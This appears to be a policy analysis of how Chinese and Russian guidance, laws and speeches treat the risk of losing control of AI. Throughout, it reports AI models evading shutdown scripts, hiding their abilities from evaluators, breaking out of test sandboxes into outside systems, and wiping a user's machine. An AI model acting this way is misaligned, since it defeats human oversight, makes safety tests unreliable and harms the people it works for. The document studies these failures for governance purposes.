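Since 2024 China's own technical guidance has described loss of control more plainly than anything China has agreed with BRICS, the SCO or the founders of WAICO. On 12 September 2026 China and the other BRICS members adopted the New Delhi Declaration, and its published abridgement does not mention loss of control. Two days later a Chinese standards committee released a document that covers, among other things, AI models that disable the scripts meant to shut them down. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) reports that the committee released it at the opening of a national cybersecurity week in Jinan. China's technical guidance is voluntary, however, and its binding rules on AI mostly deal with other harms.

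### Three versions of the AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260, a standards committee under the Cyberspace Administration of China, writes many of the country's technical standards for AI. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the Administration as China's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. TC260 has issued an AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. Each edition lists risks, pairs them with technical countermeasures, and includes advice for the people who build and use AI.

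TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists loss of control last among its risks, in a group called "ethical risks" that otherwise covers discrimination and disruption of the social order. One sentence describes AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and tries to take control from humans. The passage counts as "recognised" because both the hazard and its cause are clear. The description somewhat resembles science fiction, since an AI system does not have to be self-aware to evade its operators.

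A table at the end of version 1.0 matches each risk with countermeasures. It lists only one technical measure for uncontrollable AI: emergency controls on AI used in government, critical infrastructure and other key sectors. A power company could use such controls to disconnect a dangerous system, but they would have no effect at the laboratory where the system first appeared.

Other parts of version 1.0 contain more useful advice, though the drafters did not link most of it to loss of control:

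- **Developers** should find reliable alignment algorithms, test models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) and be able to return to an earlier version.
- **Service providers** should monitor risks in real time and report safety incidents to the authorities.
- **Users in key sectors** should keep AI under human control and be able to switch quickly to manual methods.
- **The state** should register systems above a certain computing threshold, and plan and rehearse its response to emergencies.

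Version 2.0 followed in September 2025. It added a sudden leap in intelligence to the start of the scenario and a governing principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control", according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Among the improved countermeasures, Sheehan and Singer point to "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations, and to a human control system at critical stages so that people keep the final decision.

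SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains that the new version adds five levels of severity and a third category of "derivative" risks, meaning AI's wider effects on society and the environment. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* lists AI escaping human control as a derivative risk, alongside job losses and electricity use. Geopolitechs dates this category to version 1.0, but the 2024 text of that version does not include it. Version 2.0 also arranges its advice by stage of an AI system's life instead of by type of organisation. This suits a company that both trains and deploys a model, but makes it harder to tell who is answerable when several companies share the work.

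TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) makes the biggest change. Its preface says that AI is showing signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development, and that people should watch whether the pace and direction of this process will exceed human foresight and control. The framework also lists "behaviour deviating from expectations" as an inherent risk of AI models. It says that, to complete a task, a model may take permissions and resources without authorisation, get around safety protections, deceive evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions.

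A boxed note gives examples from industry reports. Some models kept working after being told to stop by altering or disabling the shutdown script. Others detected that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done. Models have also broken out of isolation and entered real outside systems to improve their test scores. The last example closely resembles the intrusion by OpenAI's agents, though the note does not name a company. According to the drafters, such behaviour threatens people's ability to control and interrupt AI and makes safety tests less reliable.

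Moving the hazard from ethical risks to inherent model risks makes different people responsible for it. Ethics committees and social policy can address AI's effects on society, but if a model resists shutdown because of how it was trained, the engineers who trained it have to fix that. A general reference to AI escaping human control remains among the derivative risks, so the hazard now appears in more than one place.

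| | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | AI gains resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and tries to seize control | A similar scenario that begins with a sudden leap in intelligence | Models resist shutdown, deceive evaluators and break into outside systems |
| Place in the classification | Last of the "ethical risks" | Derivative risks; also a governing principle | Inherent model risks, cybersecurity risks and derivative risks; also a governing principle |
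| Notable measures | Emergency controls in key sectors | Circuit breakers, one-click control, final decisions by humans | A separate appendix on managing the risks of agents |
| Reading | Recognised | Recognised | Recognised |

Version 3.0 also has an entry on cyberattacks that no human ordered, in which an agent with a legitimate task crosses a boundary, forms the intention to attack by itself and carries out the attack. At Bishkek the same month, China and the other SCO members described only AI that somebody uses against people or states. Chinese technical officials have therefore identified a kind of attack that SCO doctrine could lead a security service to mistake for one that somebody ordered.

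Responsibility falls mainly on companies. State television's CCTV News (央视新闻) reports in *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that companies should build safety into every step from design to retirement, while government departments improve rules, standards and monitoring. Companies would assess themselves, third parties would verify the results and regulators would make spot checks. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre of the Cyberspace Administration, told the broadcaster that routine testing was still lacking for poisoned training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and the strength of guardrails. He did not mention tests of whether a model resists shutdown, although version 3.0 of the framework seems to call for them.

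### Shikong, kekong and duiqi

*Shikong* (失控) is the usual Chinese word for loss of control. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from a security studies centre in Beijing, reports that Chinese literature has no established definition of the word as applied to AI. In general use, it can mean either that a thing stops working according to set rules or people's wishes, or that people can no longer steer and manage it. A runaway lift is *shikong* in the first sense even if a technician can stop it with a switch.

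The English version of the 2024 framework uses "loss of control" for a failure in sectors such as energy and transport that results from "improper use or external attacks". It lists the risk of AI seizing control from humans under a different heading, "Risks of AI becoming uncontrollable in the future", so readers can easily confuse the two. Version 2.0, as Sheehan and Singer quote it, also uses "loss of control" for the spread of knowledge about missiles and weapons of mass destruction. That passage is about misuse by terrorists.

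Translation can also change how certain a warning sounds. The official English translation of version 1.0 says "there is a risk" of AI seizing control, while The Straits Times reports the warning as saying that this "could not be ruled out". The newspaper's wording is weaker and closer to the Chinese.

Xi Jinping used *kekong* (可控), or "controllable", in two ways in a speech to the Politburo in April 2025. He asked for AI hardware and software that is *zizhu kekong*, meaning that China can make and run it without foreign suppliers, and for AI that is safe, reliable and *kekong*. *Zizhu* can mean "autonomous", so a literal translation of the first phrase might read "autonomous and controllable AI systems", which sounds like a call to keep autonomous machines under control.

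Specialists disagree about the other phrase, "safe, reliable and controllable". Sheehan reads it mainly as a demand for state control, but *AI Safety in China #20*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, interprets its use in an essay on China's national security as a sign of concern about losing control of AI. The phrase is used too widely to show which reading is right. Version 3.0 of the framework is much clearer, because it uses "controllability" next to "interruptibility" in a passage about models that ignore a command to stop.

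The Chinese word for alignment is *duiqi* (对齐), literally "to line up". One entry in version 3.0 warns that too little safety alignment during training will leave a model without a firm grasp of safety rules, which is close to the usual technical sense. Another warns that false or biased training data can affect a model's alignment with values and even lead it to produce illegal information. Chinese law prohibits a good deal of political content, so a Chinese developer who reports progress on alignment may mean that a model pursues its users' goals more faithfully, or that it avoids banned subjects more reliably.

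### Speeches and plans

In his April 2025 speech, Xi said that AI brings unprecedented risks as well as opportunities. He called for laws and for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. The speech counts as "translated" because Xi did not describe how people might lose control of AI.

In July 2026 he came closer to the framework's terms. The Straits Times reports that he asked the authorities to pay attention to both "intrinsic and derivative" risks of AI, two of the framework's categories. China's Chair's Statement from the same conference repeats the April speech's list of monitoring, warning and emergency response. The principle on loss of control in version 3.0, published two months later, has the same list, but puts it after a sentence about preventing agents' behaviour from going out of control. The Chair's Statement has no such sentence. Chinese officials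 were using the same agreed wording for two audiences and named loss of control only in the domestic text.

Other senior officials have warned about competition and foreign powers. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that one of China's top seven officials warned against unrestrained AI competition at the World Economic Forum in Davos. According to The Straits Times, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote in September 2026 that advanced American models could seriously threaten China's critical information infrastructure. He treats the danger as coming from abroad, much as the SCO's documents do.

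The planning documents are less specific than the framework. The Party's recommendations for the 2026 to 2030 five-year plan, published in October 2025, call for stronger governance of AI through laws, policies and ethical rules. They also list AI, along with biology, nuclear technology and space, among the emerging fields in which China should build up its national security capacity. The Party evidently regards AI as dangerous enough for national security planning but does not say in what way, so the passage is "translated" at most.

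China has also begun to plan for AI emergencies. In September 2025 TC260 published practice guidelines for classifying AI security incidents by type and severity and responding to them. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* notes that the guidelines do not explicitly address frontier risks. They were not written for loss-of-control incidents, but an official could use them to report one and rank its severity.

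Scholars inside Party institutions have been bolder. Weng (2025), in *从二阶防控到四阶规避*, uses an AI "Chernobyl accident" as a metaphor for the disaster that policy must prevent, and recommends safety thresholds, worst-case planning and redundant safeguards. Weng is a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials. As a student's work, the article is not Party policy, but it shows that someone in such an institution can discuss AI catastrophe openly and with money from a state social science fund.

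### Binding rules and recommendations

| Text | Status | Relevance to loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law, amended text in force from January 2026 | Binding law | Mentions AI safety in general terms; no new duties for AI developers |
| Rules on AI companions | Binding regulation | Deals with dependence and the protection of minors |
| Supreme People's Court opinion on AI liability, 2026 | Guidance that courts follow | More autonomous AI means a higher duty of care for its developer and provider |
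| Guidelines on AI agents, May 2026 | Official guidance | Names "operational loss of control"; asks developers to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour |
| AI emergency-response guidelines, 2025 | Voluntary standard | Frontier risks not addressed explicitly |
| AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 to 2026 | Voluntary | Describes the hazard directly |

The texts that describe loss of control most clearly have the least legal force. The new AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law is mainly a policy signal, according to Concordia AI. Inside Privacy's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law and Incident Reporting Regime* connects the amendments with a wider effort to strengthen enforcement, but regulators can enforce only the duties that the law contains. The companion rules do contain firm duties, such as a ban on "virtual partner" services for minors, though regulators dropped some requirements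 that companies would have struggled to implement at scale, as Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports.

The guidelines on agents are the most promising of the official texts. In them, China's cyberspace regulator and other bodies ask developers to get better at discovering, interrupting and reversing improper behaviour by agents, The Straits Times reports. They also say that users should keep the final decision over what an agent does autonomously. In the earlier example of a customs agent that used an administrator's password to change payment records, a developer following this guidance would have had to provide a way to block the agent and undo its changes, but the customs authority would still have needed to notice the changes.

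The courts could give developers another reason to be careful. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, explains that the Supreme People's Court wants fault-based liability for generative AI software, so an injured person cannot win by proving harm alone. But the official commentary adds that the more autonomous the system, the higher the developer's and provider's duty of care relative to the user's. An importer who lost money because of the customs agent would have a better case if the company had given the agent wide freedom and weak limits. Liability applies only after someone has suffered a loss and can identify a defendant, so it is a poor defence against very large-scale harm.

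Voluntary texts in China can still guide regulators or become binding standards. The legal scholar Wen Yuheng told the state broadcaster CCTV News (央视新闻) in *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that regulators can use version 3.0 as a yardstick when they supervise companies. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would. TC260 drafted a plan for a system of AI safety standards four months after publishing version 1.0, and some of the resulting standards, on labelling AI-generated content, have already taken effect.

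Loss of control has not yet been through this process. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* reports that the first national standards on AI security address current harms, not frontier risks. More encouragingly, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* lists agent safety and guardrails among TC260's priorities for 2026. A general AI law could also impose duties. Chinese legislators were in no hurry to pass one in 2025, but a foreign ministry official told a UN meeting in August 2026 that China was speeding up its research on broader legislation.

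### Expert frameworks and tests

Chinese researchers have gone well beyond the official texts. In 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and Concordia AI published a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* with "red lines" for intolerable outcomes and "yellow lines" as early warnings. The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, notes to a podcast interview with Concordia's chief executive, describes it as China's first comprehensive framework for severe risks from general-purpose AI. A companion study tested more than 20 models in seven risk areas, including self-replication, strategic deception and uncontrolled AI research. It found that no model had crossed a red line, but a few reasoning models had crossed yellow lines for deception or self-replication.

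These were mid-2025 models, and later results look worse. Concordia now runs a platform that tests frontier models independently. According to the headline in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, the platform's update for the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. In August Concordia reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The same month, Moonshot's Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, got out of a test environment run by Britain's AI Security Institute, so Chinese officials can no longer treat such behaviour as a problem only with American models.

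The number of models that outsiders have tested doesn't show how many developers test for loss of control themselves. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed voluntary commitments to set up safety teams and test their models, among other things. Zhipu, now called Z.AI, had already signed similar commitments alongside Western companies at the Seoul AI summit that May. Such commitments are useful mainly if the companies publish their test results, because otherwise a company can test for offensive language and call it safety testing.

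Ding reports in *ChinAI #351* that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, invited companies to register their models for assessment in June and July 2026 and promised to issue certificates and publish the results. Participation is voluntary, so companies with the most worrying models can stay away.

Experts disagree about how urgent the problem is. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report by a major state-affiliated think tank, probably CAICT, that acknowledges the risk of losing control of AGI but ranks it medium-to-low priority because it is unlikely in the near term. CAICT's evaluators found that most of the coding models they tested lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks, a more immediate and more easily measured problem. Concordia reports in the same issue that an expert committee of the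 World Internet Conference, a Chinese-led forum, proposed a framework for frontier AI centred on the United Nations. Chinese experts who take frontier risk seriously often want the UN to lead on it, as Chinese diplomats do.

Agents have since brought the subject down to earth. Li (李, 2026), in *自主性不断增强 AI智能体如何守住安全边界*, a report for *China Youth Daily*, recounts what happened to a student of Xu Ke, a professor at Tsinghua University. The student told an agent to reproduce a software flaw inside a sandbox. The agent tried it on the student's work computer instead and wiped all the data. Xu told the story at a national computing conference in October 2026, where another speaker proposed four limits on AI systems:

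- They may plan for themselves but not rewrite their ultimate goals.
- They may improve themselves but not approve their own evolution.
- They may use resources but not expand them on their own initiative.
- They may call on software tools but not widen their own permissions.

These limits would fit easily into a Western discussion of alignment. They are also more precise than any of the "human control" phrases in BRICS or SCO texts, because a tester can check whether an agent has increased its own permissions.

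Wei Tao, a vice-president of Ant Group, took a different view of agents at the conference, saying that security specialists never worry about how bad an agent is, because they see it as clever but naive and very easy to mislead. In that view, the real danger is still the person who misleads the agent. Xu's story fits this view poorly, because nobody had tricked the agent.

### Concern, political control and diplomacy

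Sceptics could attribute the Chinese texts to domestic politics and diplomacy rather than to any fear in government of losing control of AI. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Party wants AI as a source of national strength, with its own political goals at the centre, and that parts of the state's idea of AI safety are "fundamentally unsafe" by the standards of freer societies. Sheehan and Singer agree that the main motive for China's binding AI rules has been control over politically sensitive content. Diplomacy could also explain the framework, which TC260 presented as a way to carry out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative. TC260 publishes each edition in English as well as Chinese.

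The idea that Chinese officials wrote about loss of control mainly to impress foreigners does not fit the evidence well. If that were their main aim, their international texts should describe the risk most clearly, but those texts are the vaguest. Sheehan and Singer also note that the regulator released version 2.0 during a domestic cybersecurity week rather than at the UN General Assembly a week later, where China promoted a plan for spreading AI through the economy.

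The political explanation is harder to dismiss, but it is compatible with genuine concern. A party that wants to control everything important has reason to fear a machine that nobody controls. Sheehan and Singer make this point when they write of AI escaping human "and therefore the party's" control. The two motives also appear together in a commentary that Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote on version 2.0 and the Cyberspace Administration published on its website. According to China Daily's (2025) summary, the framework is meant to protect national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival.

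The motives would lead to different tests, though. A regulator who cares only about political content needs to check a model's output. Fear of losing control would call for testing how an agent behaves when it detects no monitoring, and whether people can stop it. The framework now describes such behaviour in detail, but the gaps Wang Zhiwei described to CCTV News suggest that routine testing does not yet cover it adequately.

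The evidence on staff is better. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs a new standards group on AI safety, with deputies from the national computer emergency centre, CAICT, a police research institute and a security evaluation centre. At its first meeting, in March 2026, he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". His appointment suggests that officials are interested in more than censorship, though the police and security institutes will also have other priorities. Concordia reports that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has a new safety department.

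China's total spending on AI is enormous and highly visible, but support for work on loss of control is harder to trace and shows up mostly in scattered grants and in the salaries of people at laboratories like Zhou's. There may not be much more, and the outlook of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) suggests why. The preface to its January 2026 report on AI safety describes safety as a core to be embedded in the "flywheel" of development, so that the industry can grow well. Officials who think this way will readily pay for safeguards that help companies sell AI, but research on a remote catastrophe is harder to justify.

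Enforcement is the weakest part of the record. Chinese regulators have extensive experience making companies register models, filter content and label images, so they could presumably require shutdown tests, but so far they have only recommended such measures. This suggests that the state's technical advisers are sincerely concerned about loss of control and that this concern has reached its leaders, but that it still ranks below economic growth and political content. The agent-safety standards on TC260's list for 2026 will be an early sign of whether these priorities are changing, particularly if they require developers to show that an agent stops when told to.

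## Russian strategies, codes and expert writing

In 2021, Russian companies adopted a code of ethics with a clause on controlling AI that improves itself. This was two years before the Bletchley summit and three before China's first AI Safety Governance Framework. The code is voluntary and relies mainly on state control to address the danger. Russia's official strategies and laws have concentrated on other threats, chiefly foreign suppliers, sanctions and foreign values. They respond to these threats by promoting "sovereign" AI, which Russian organisations build and run in Russia.

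### Recursive self-improvement in the 2021 code

The AI Alliance, an association of large Russian technology companies, runs the secretariat for *Кодекс этики в сфере искусственного интеллекта* (2021), the Code of Ethics in the Field of Artificial Intelligence. Clause 2.9 of the code is titled "Control of recursive self-improvement of AI systems".

The clause recommends that developers, operators and others cooperate to identify and verify information about ways of creating universal or "strong" AI, roughly what English speakers call AGI, and to prevent possible threats from such systems. It also says that the state should control the use of strong AI.

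Neither sentence of the clause describes a threat, so most of its meaning comes from the heading. In 2022, BRICS leaders included "singularity" in a list of concerns without saying what should be done about it. The Russian code goes further by naming a process within AI development, calling for its control, and attributing the threats to the systems rather than their users. The clause only just counts as "recognised", and a stricter reader could classify it as "translated".

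The Russian clause covers the same kind of hazard as the Bletchley Declaration and Chinese technical guidance, but its remedy is to give the national government the final say. The Bletchley signatories wanted developers to test their models, and the Chinese guidance calls for circuit breakers and alignment methods.

A serious argument for this is that a company that fears its competitors may keep training a dangerous model, while a government can order all the companies on its territory to stop and can keep a dangerous technique secret. But a government's authority over a company does not enable the company's engineers to stop a system that evades them. The government may also be racing other governments, which would give it the same reason to continue as the companies had.

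Another gap is that the clause applies state control to the *use* of strong AI but leaves its creation to voluntary cooperation. OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems in 2026 while the company was still training and testing them, so control that begins with use could come too late. The clause also doesn't specify an agency, threshold or test.

Other parts of the code would be more useful to an engineer. Developers and operators should keep records of a system's work and, where reasonable, let people cancel its important decisions. They should tell one another about critical vulnerabilities, and the code encourages independent risk assessment for critical applications. A person or a company must always answer for the consequences of an AI system's actions. The code does not connect any of these measures to strong AI, much as China's first framework does not connect its best advice to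 loss of control.

The code applies only to civilian AI. Joining is voluntary, but the authorities may consider membership when they award support. This gives companies that want state money more reason to sign the code than to report strange behavior in their own models.

### Threats in the strategy and the 2026 law

Vladimir Putin approved Russia's national AI strategy by decree in October 2019. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which published an English translation as *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019), says the strategy's goals are meant to make Russia a leading AI power. CSET's *Russia's AI Strategy* (2019) lists security, technological sovereignty, human rights and transparency among the strategy's basic principles.

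At that time officials were mainly afraid of falling behind. On a page translated in CSET's *Development of Artificial Intelligence*, the economy ministry warned that without attention from the state Russia could miss "a potential technological breakthrough". The strategy does discuss strong AI. It calls creating it a complex scientific problem and says that a solution could have negative consequences because of the social and technological changes that accompany AI. It does not mention a system with goals of its own, so this passage is closest to "replaced".

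By 2024 sanctions had become a main concern. Putin signed about 40 pages of amendments that February, TASS reported, and one addition attributes new challenges partly to "unilateral restrictive measures introduced by unfriendly countries". DataGuidance's *Russia* notes that they also added a definition of strong AI. The definition gave Russian officials an agreed term for the kind of system that clause 2.9 of the code addresses, but it imposes no obligations.

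The law that Putin signed in July 2026 would have been an obvious place for such an obligation. It covers "large fundamental models", which Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) describes as programs with at least a billion parameters that perform many intellectual tasks at a human level. That threshold is very low, since models of that size now run on phones, so the law does not single out frontier AI. Its definition, like the African Union's definition of AI, describes systems that work towards targets set by people, so it barely allows for misalignment.

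According to Interfax, the law is meant to speed up the development and adoption of these models, ensure national and technological independence, and protect the safety of "individuals, society and the state". The wording is standard in Russian security law, and its term *bezopasnost* could mean either safety or security. The practical measures concern localisation, developers' access to training data, and the government's power to reserve sensitive uses for Russian models. None of the measures Interfax describes would require a developer to test whether a model resists shutdown. The provisions on independence count as "replaced".

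Business objections had already narrowed the law. National Capital's *Government Policy in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the government revised the most controversial provisions in May. In June the drafters left data centres, cross-border models and liability for the results of neural networks to later acts, according to www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026). Liability matters most of the three for loss of control, because a company that must pay for what its agent does has a reason to limit the agent's permissions.

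### What makes a model trusted or sovereign

Russian officials use two adjectives for AI they approve of. *Doverennyy* (доверенный) means "trusted", in the sense of vouched for, and *suverennyy* (суверенный) means "sovereign". The meaning of *doverennyy* varies between official texts, although the word sounds like a judgement about how a system behaves.

| Term | Where it appears | What qualifies |
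|---|---|---|
| Trust in an AI system | National standard GOST R 59276, 2020 | Users, and regulators where necessary, are confident that the system can do its assigned tasks to the required quality |
| Trusted AI technologies | National strategy as amended in 2024 | They meet safety standards, follow ethical principles, and exclude harm to people or to the interests of society and the state |
| Trusted hardware and software | Government rules for critical infrastructure, 2023 | Products are on official registers, mainly of Russian goods, and have certified protection |
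| National model | AI law, June 2026 draft | The key development is Russian, but open-source components are allowed |
| Sovereign model | AI law, June 2026 draft | A Russian legal entity creates all of it and it runs on infrastructure in Russia |

The 2020 standard would miss some important failures, because an agent that cheats on its tests or uses someone else's password to finish a job may still deliver work of excellent quality. The definition in the amended strategy is much broader and is not limited to intended harm. Taken literally, it would exclude a misaligned system, but it would probably also exclude every large model, since no developer can show that a general-purpose model cannot cause harm. The rules for critical infrastructure are the easiest to check because they depend largely on where a product comes from.

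The AI law also prioritizes a model's origin. The May draft had three categories of model (sovereign, national and trusted), according to National Capital. Interfax reports only the first two in the law Putin signed.

Sovereign models must also meet a requirement on values. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko has said that AI models must fully correspond to Russian legislation and "traditional spiritual and moral values", Interfax reports. Engineers could use alignment techniques to meet this requirement, as Chinese developers do to keep models away from banned subjects. But a model that repeats every approved value can still hide what it is doing from its operators.

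Sovereign AI would still help with some loss-of-control incidents. In the earlier customs agent example, the authority did not know whom to contact at the foreign developer. A sovereign model would have a Russian developer, so a regulator could summon its engineers the same day and demand the logs. The authority also would not depend on a foreign company to share test results.

These advantages apply after a model has misbehaved. Building a model in Russia does not make it better aligned, and a developer that avoids foreign components may also miss foreign research on testing. The state wants domestic models widely used, which could push officials to accept them before anyone has tested them properly. Gateway to Russia's *How AI is developing in Russia* cites the strategy's expectation that AI will add about 11.2 trillion roubles to GDP by 2030, up from 0.2 trillion in 2022.

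### Putin on buttons, values and cunning networks

Putin has for several years described AI as a question of sovereignty. In November 2023, three weeks after the Bletchley summit, he called a Western monopoly on AI "dangerous", according to the Asharq Al-Awsat headline *Putin to Boost AI Work in Russia to Fight ‘Dangerous’ Western Monopoly*. Two years later he presented AI as crucial to the country's state, technological and value sovereignty, in the words of a sponsored article in The Peninsula, *AI-based solutions are crucial to state, technological, and value sovereignty of country* (2025).

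Putin created a presidential commission on AI in February 2026. Its purpose, according to the decree quoted in Business Magazine's *Putin Signs Decree Establishing Commission on AI Technology Development* (2026), is to make policy more effective on creating AI and introducing it into the economy, social services and public administration. The commission is a plausible place to start if Russia ever puts strong AI under state control, as the code recommends, but its stated purpose is development.

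At a Kremlin meeting in April, Putin asked for domestic products that are as sovereign as possible. www1.ru's *The Kremlin Discusses a Complete Transition to Sovereign AI* (2026) reports that he wanted foundation models to be developed and trained entirely without foreign algorithm libraries, and that the meeting linked AI to national defence. This requirement is stricter than the law's "national" category, which allows open-source components.

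Putin gave his fullest recent account of the dangers on 26 November 2026 at AI Journey, an annual Moscow conference organised by the state-controlled bank Sberbank. He said that Russia must not end up in a situation where outsiders "press a button and everything stops working", as Kommersant's *Путин: нельзя допустить использования ИИ против России* (2026) reports. He considered it no less dangerous for outsiders to use a program covertly in their own interests, and recalled that foreign partners had "simply left" and put Russian companies in a difficult position.

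Putin's button remark is almost the opposite of a worry about loss of control. AI safety researchers want a reliable way to switch a system off and fear that it may not work, whereas Putin fears a switch that works perfectly but belongs to someone else. A Russian model would remove the foreign button, but its operators would still need their own way to switch it off.

Putin also warned that a model trained on foreign values "imperceptibly" suggests them to millions of people and shapes their consciousness, Kommersant reports. Such a model may be doing what its developers intended, so the warning is about a conflict between states over influence, not misalignment. This warning and the remark about the button both count as "replaced".

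Putin also mentioned dangers that come from people. Life.ru's *Путин предупредил о способности ИИ усиливать ошибки и злой умысел людей* (2026) reports him saying that AI with unlimited access to information systems can multiply the effects of human errors and attackers' actions. He also referred to "black October", specialists' name for October 2026 because of the growth in cyberattacks using AI, according to RBC's *Путин напомнил о «черном октябре», говоря о регулировании ИИ* (2026). Limiting an AI system's access would also be a good precaution against misalignment, though that was not the reason Putin gave for concern.

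Putin said that neural networks are becoming smarter and more cunning and are even trying to get round certain prohibitions, according to a paraphrase in Vesti's *Путин заявил о необходимости разграничений задач для ИИ и человека* (2026). He was calling for limits on the powers of AI agents, in the form of a list of steps they may not take without human control and participation. The remark counts as "recognised" because the hazard is a system that evades its restrictions, the system itself is the cause, and the remedy applies to agents. It is plainer than anything in the strategy or, as reported, the 2026 law.

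It is also brief, and Putin raised it among other priorities. Luan's (栾, 2026) *普京：俄需更新2036年前人工智能国家战略*, a Xinhua summary based on the Kremlin's account, gives much more space to Putin's four demands for supporting domestic models, such as a settings page where phone users can choose a Russian assistant. The summary includes the limits on agents but not the remark about cunning. Vesti reports that earlier in the speech Putin had asked for protection of critical infrastructure without "excessive bans".

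The proposed limits on agents also have a commercial purpose. According to Kommersant, Putin said that agents already conclude contracts and make payments, and he called this an "agent economy". A company needs to know whether it is bound by a deal its agent made with another company's agent, and this would be true even if every agent always followed instructions.

He wanted banks, digital platforms, business associations and the AI Alliance to agree on the rules and propose them to the government. He also suggested liability insurance for developers and for the services that use their systems. Insurers could help by charging more for an agent with wide permissions and poor logs. They are much less suited to covering a disaster that has never happened, because they have no past losses on which to base a premium and the damage might exceed what any insurer could pay.

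The companies that will help to write these rules are also selling agents. The Alliance's stand at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July included a platform on which agents from different companies negotiate directly, according to the AI Alliance's *Alexander Vedyakhin* (2026). The Alliance calls its approach "controlled autonomy" and says that businesses are moving towards "fully delegating financially significant tasks to agents". Its members know the technology well and have a commercial interest in reliable agents, but they also have an interest in keeping the list of forbidden steps short.

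### Russian writing on strong AI

Some Russian researchers have long taken catastrophic risk from AI seriously. Alexey Turchin, who has written about threats to human survival since the 2000s, published a classification of AI catastrophes with the American engineer David Denkenberger in 2018. They grouped the scenarios by whether they occur before an AI system begins to improve itself, while it is improving and trying to escape confinement, or after it has gained power and begun to pursue its goals. They argued that different kinds of catastrophe dominate at each level of capability.

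This is far more precise than clause 2.9 of the code and shows a weakness in the clause. Some of the catastrophes Turchin and Denkenberger describe happen before any self-improvement, so a government that waits for strong AI could miss them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face fit this concern, since they caused damage whether or not they counted as strong AI.

Academic writing closer to Russian institutions tends to be more philosophical. In *Искусственный интеллект в обществе*, Semenov (2023), a full member of the Russian Academy of Sciences, calls what is happening in AI a "singularity". The article, published in the Academy's proceedings, reviews the main public documents that express concern about AI. But Semenov is hopeful about information technology overall, because he sees its revolutions as extending the human personality. A reader who associates "singularity" with machines escaping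 human direction could easily mistake the article for a warning.

*Ethical Codification for Strong Artificial Intelligence as a Dilemma of “Impossible Choice”* (2024), published in a journal of the Tolstoy university in Tula, is more pessimistic. It treats the difficulty of writing an ethical code for strong AI as a forced choice in which a person risks losing the ability to choose at all. One of its two images of AI is an alienated double that arises from the one-sided progress of reason. Its language comes from psychoanalysis and postmodern philosophy and would be hard to turn into a test for an AI agent. But the article questions whether a code like Russia's can work for strong AI, a more basic doubt than whether companies will obey it.

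Degteva and Kuksova (2023) examine trust in AI in *Искусственные интеллектуальные системы и проблема «естественного» доверия*, published in a journal of MGIMO, the university that trains many Russian diplomats. They write that AI is taking over increasingly important management functions that once belonged unconditionally to people. This change is close to what Bengio and colleagues call passive loss of control. Applying the 2020 standard on trust would not reveal it, because people may hand over more decisions when a system performs well.

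Russian foreign policy specialists are also familiar with the subject. The Russian International Affairs Council, a think tank with close links to the foreign ministry, published a working paper on the international and social consequences of AI by Karelov, Karlyuk, Kolonin and colleagues (2018). Religious leaders have used stronger language. On the day of Putin's speech, RBC reported in a headline that Patriarch Kirill, head of the Russian Orthodox Church, saw the approach of the apocalypse in the development of AI.

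An opposing view is that AGI risk is a Western device for limiting competitors. This would fit with Putin's complaint about monopoly. If only the richest laboratories can afford to comply with safety rules, the rules will protect those laboratories from newcomers. A state under sanctions has particular reason to suspect that a "safety" restriction on chips or model weights is meant to hold it back.

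This suspicion is reasonable when a proposal restricts who may have the technology. It makes less sense for limits on the most capable models, because these would mainly slow American and Chinese developers and give Russian ones time to catch up. Putin's words also do not support the strong version of the suspicion, which treats loss of control as foreign propaganda. He mentioned networks that evade prohibitions at a conference devoted partly to sovereign AI, which would have been a good place to dismiss the risk.

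### Few frontier models and little public security policy

Russia has its own foundation models, including Sberbank's GigaChat and Yandex's Alice AI, both of which Putin saw at the 2025 conference, according to NEI Magazine's *Putin links nuclear buildout to Russia's AI ambitions*. These models are not among the world's most capable, so Russian developers have fewer chances than OpenAI or Moonshot to see a new model break out of a test environment, and Russian regulators have had less need to write rules for such cases. The lack of rules may reflect the state of the industry more than a belief that the danger isn't real.

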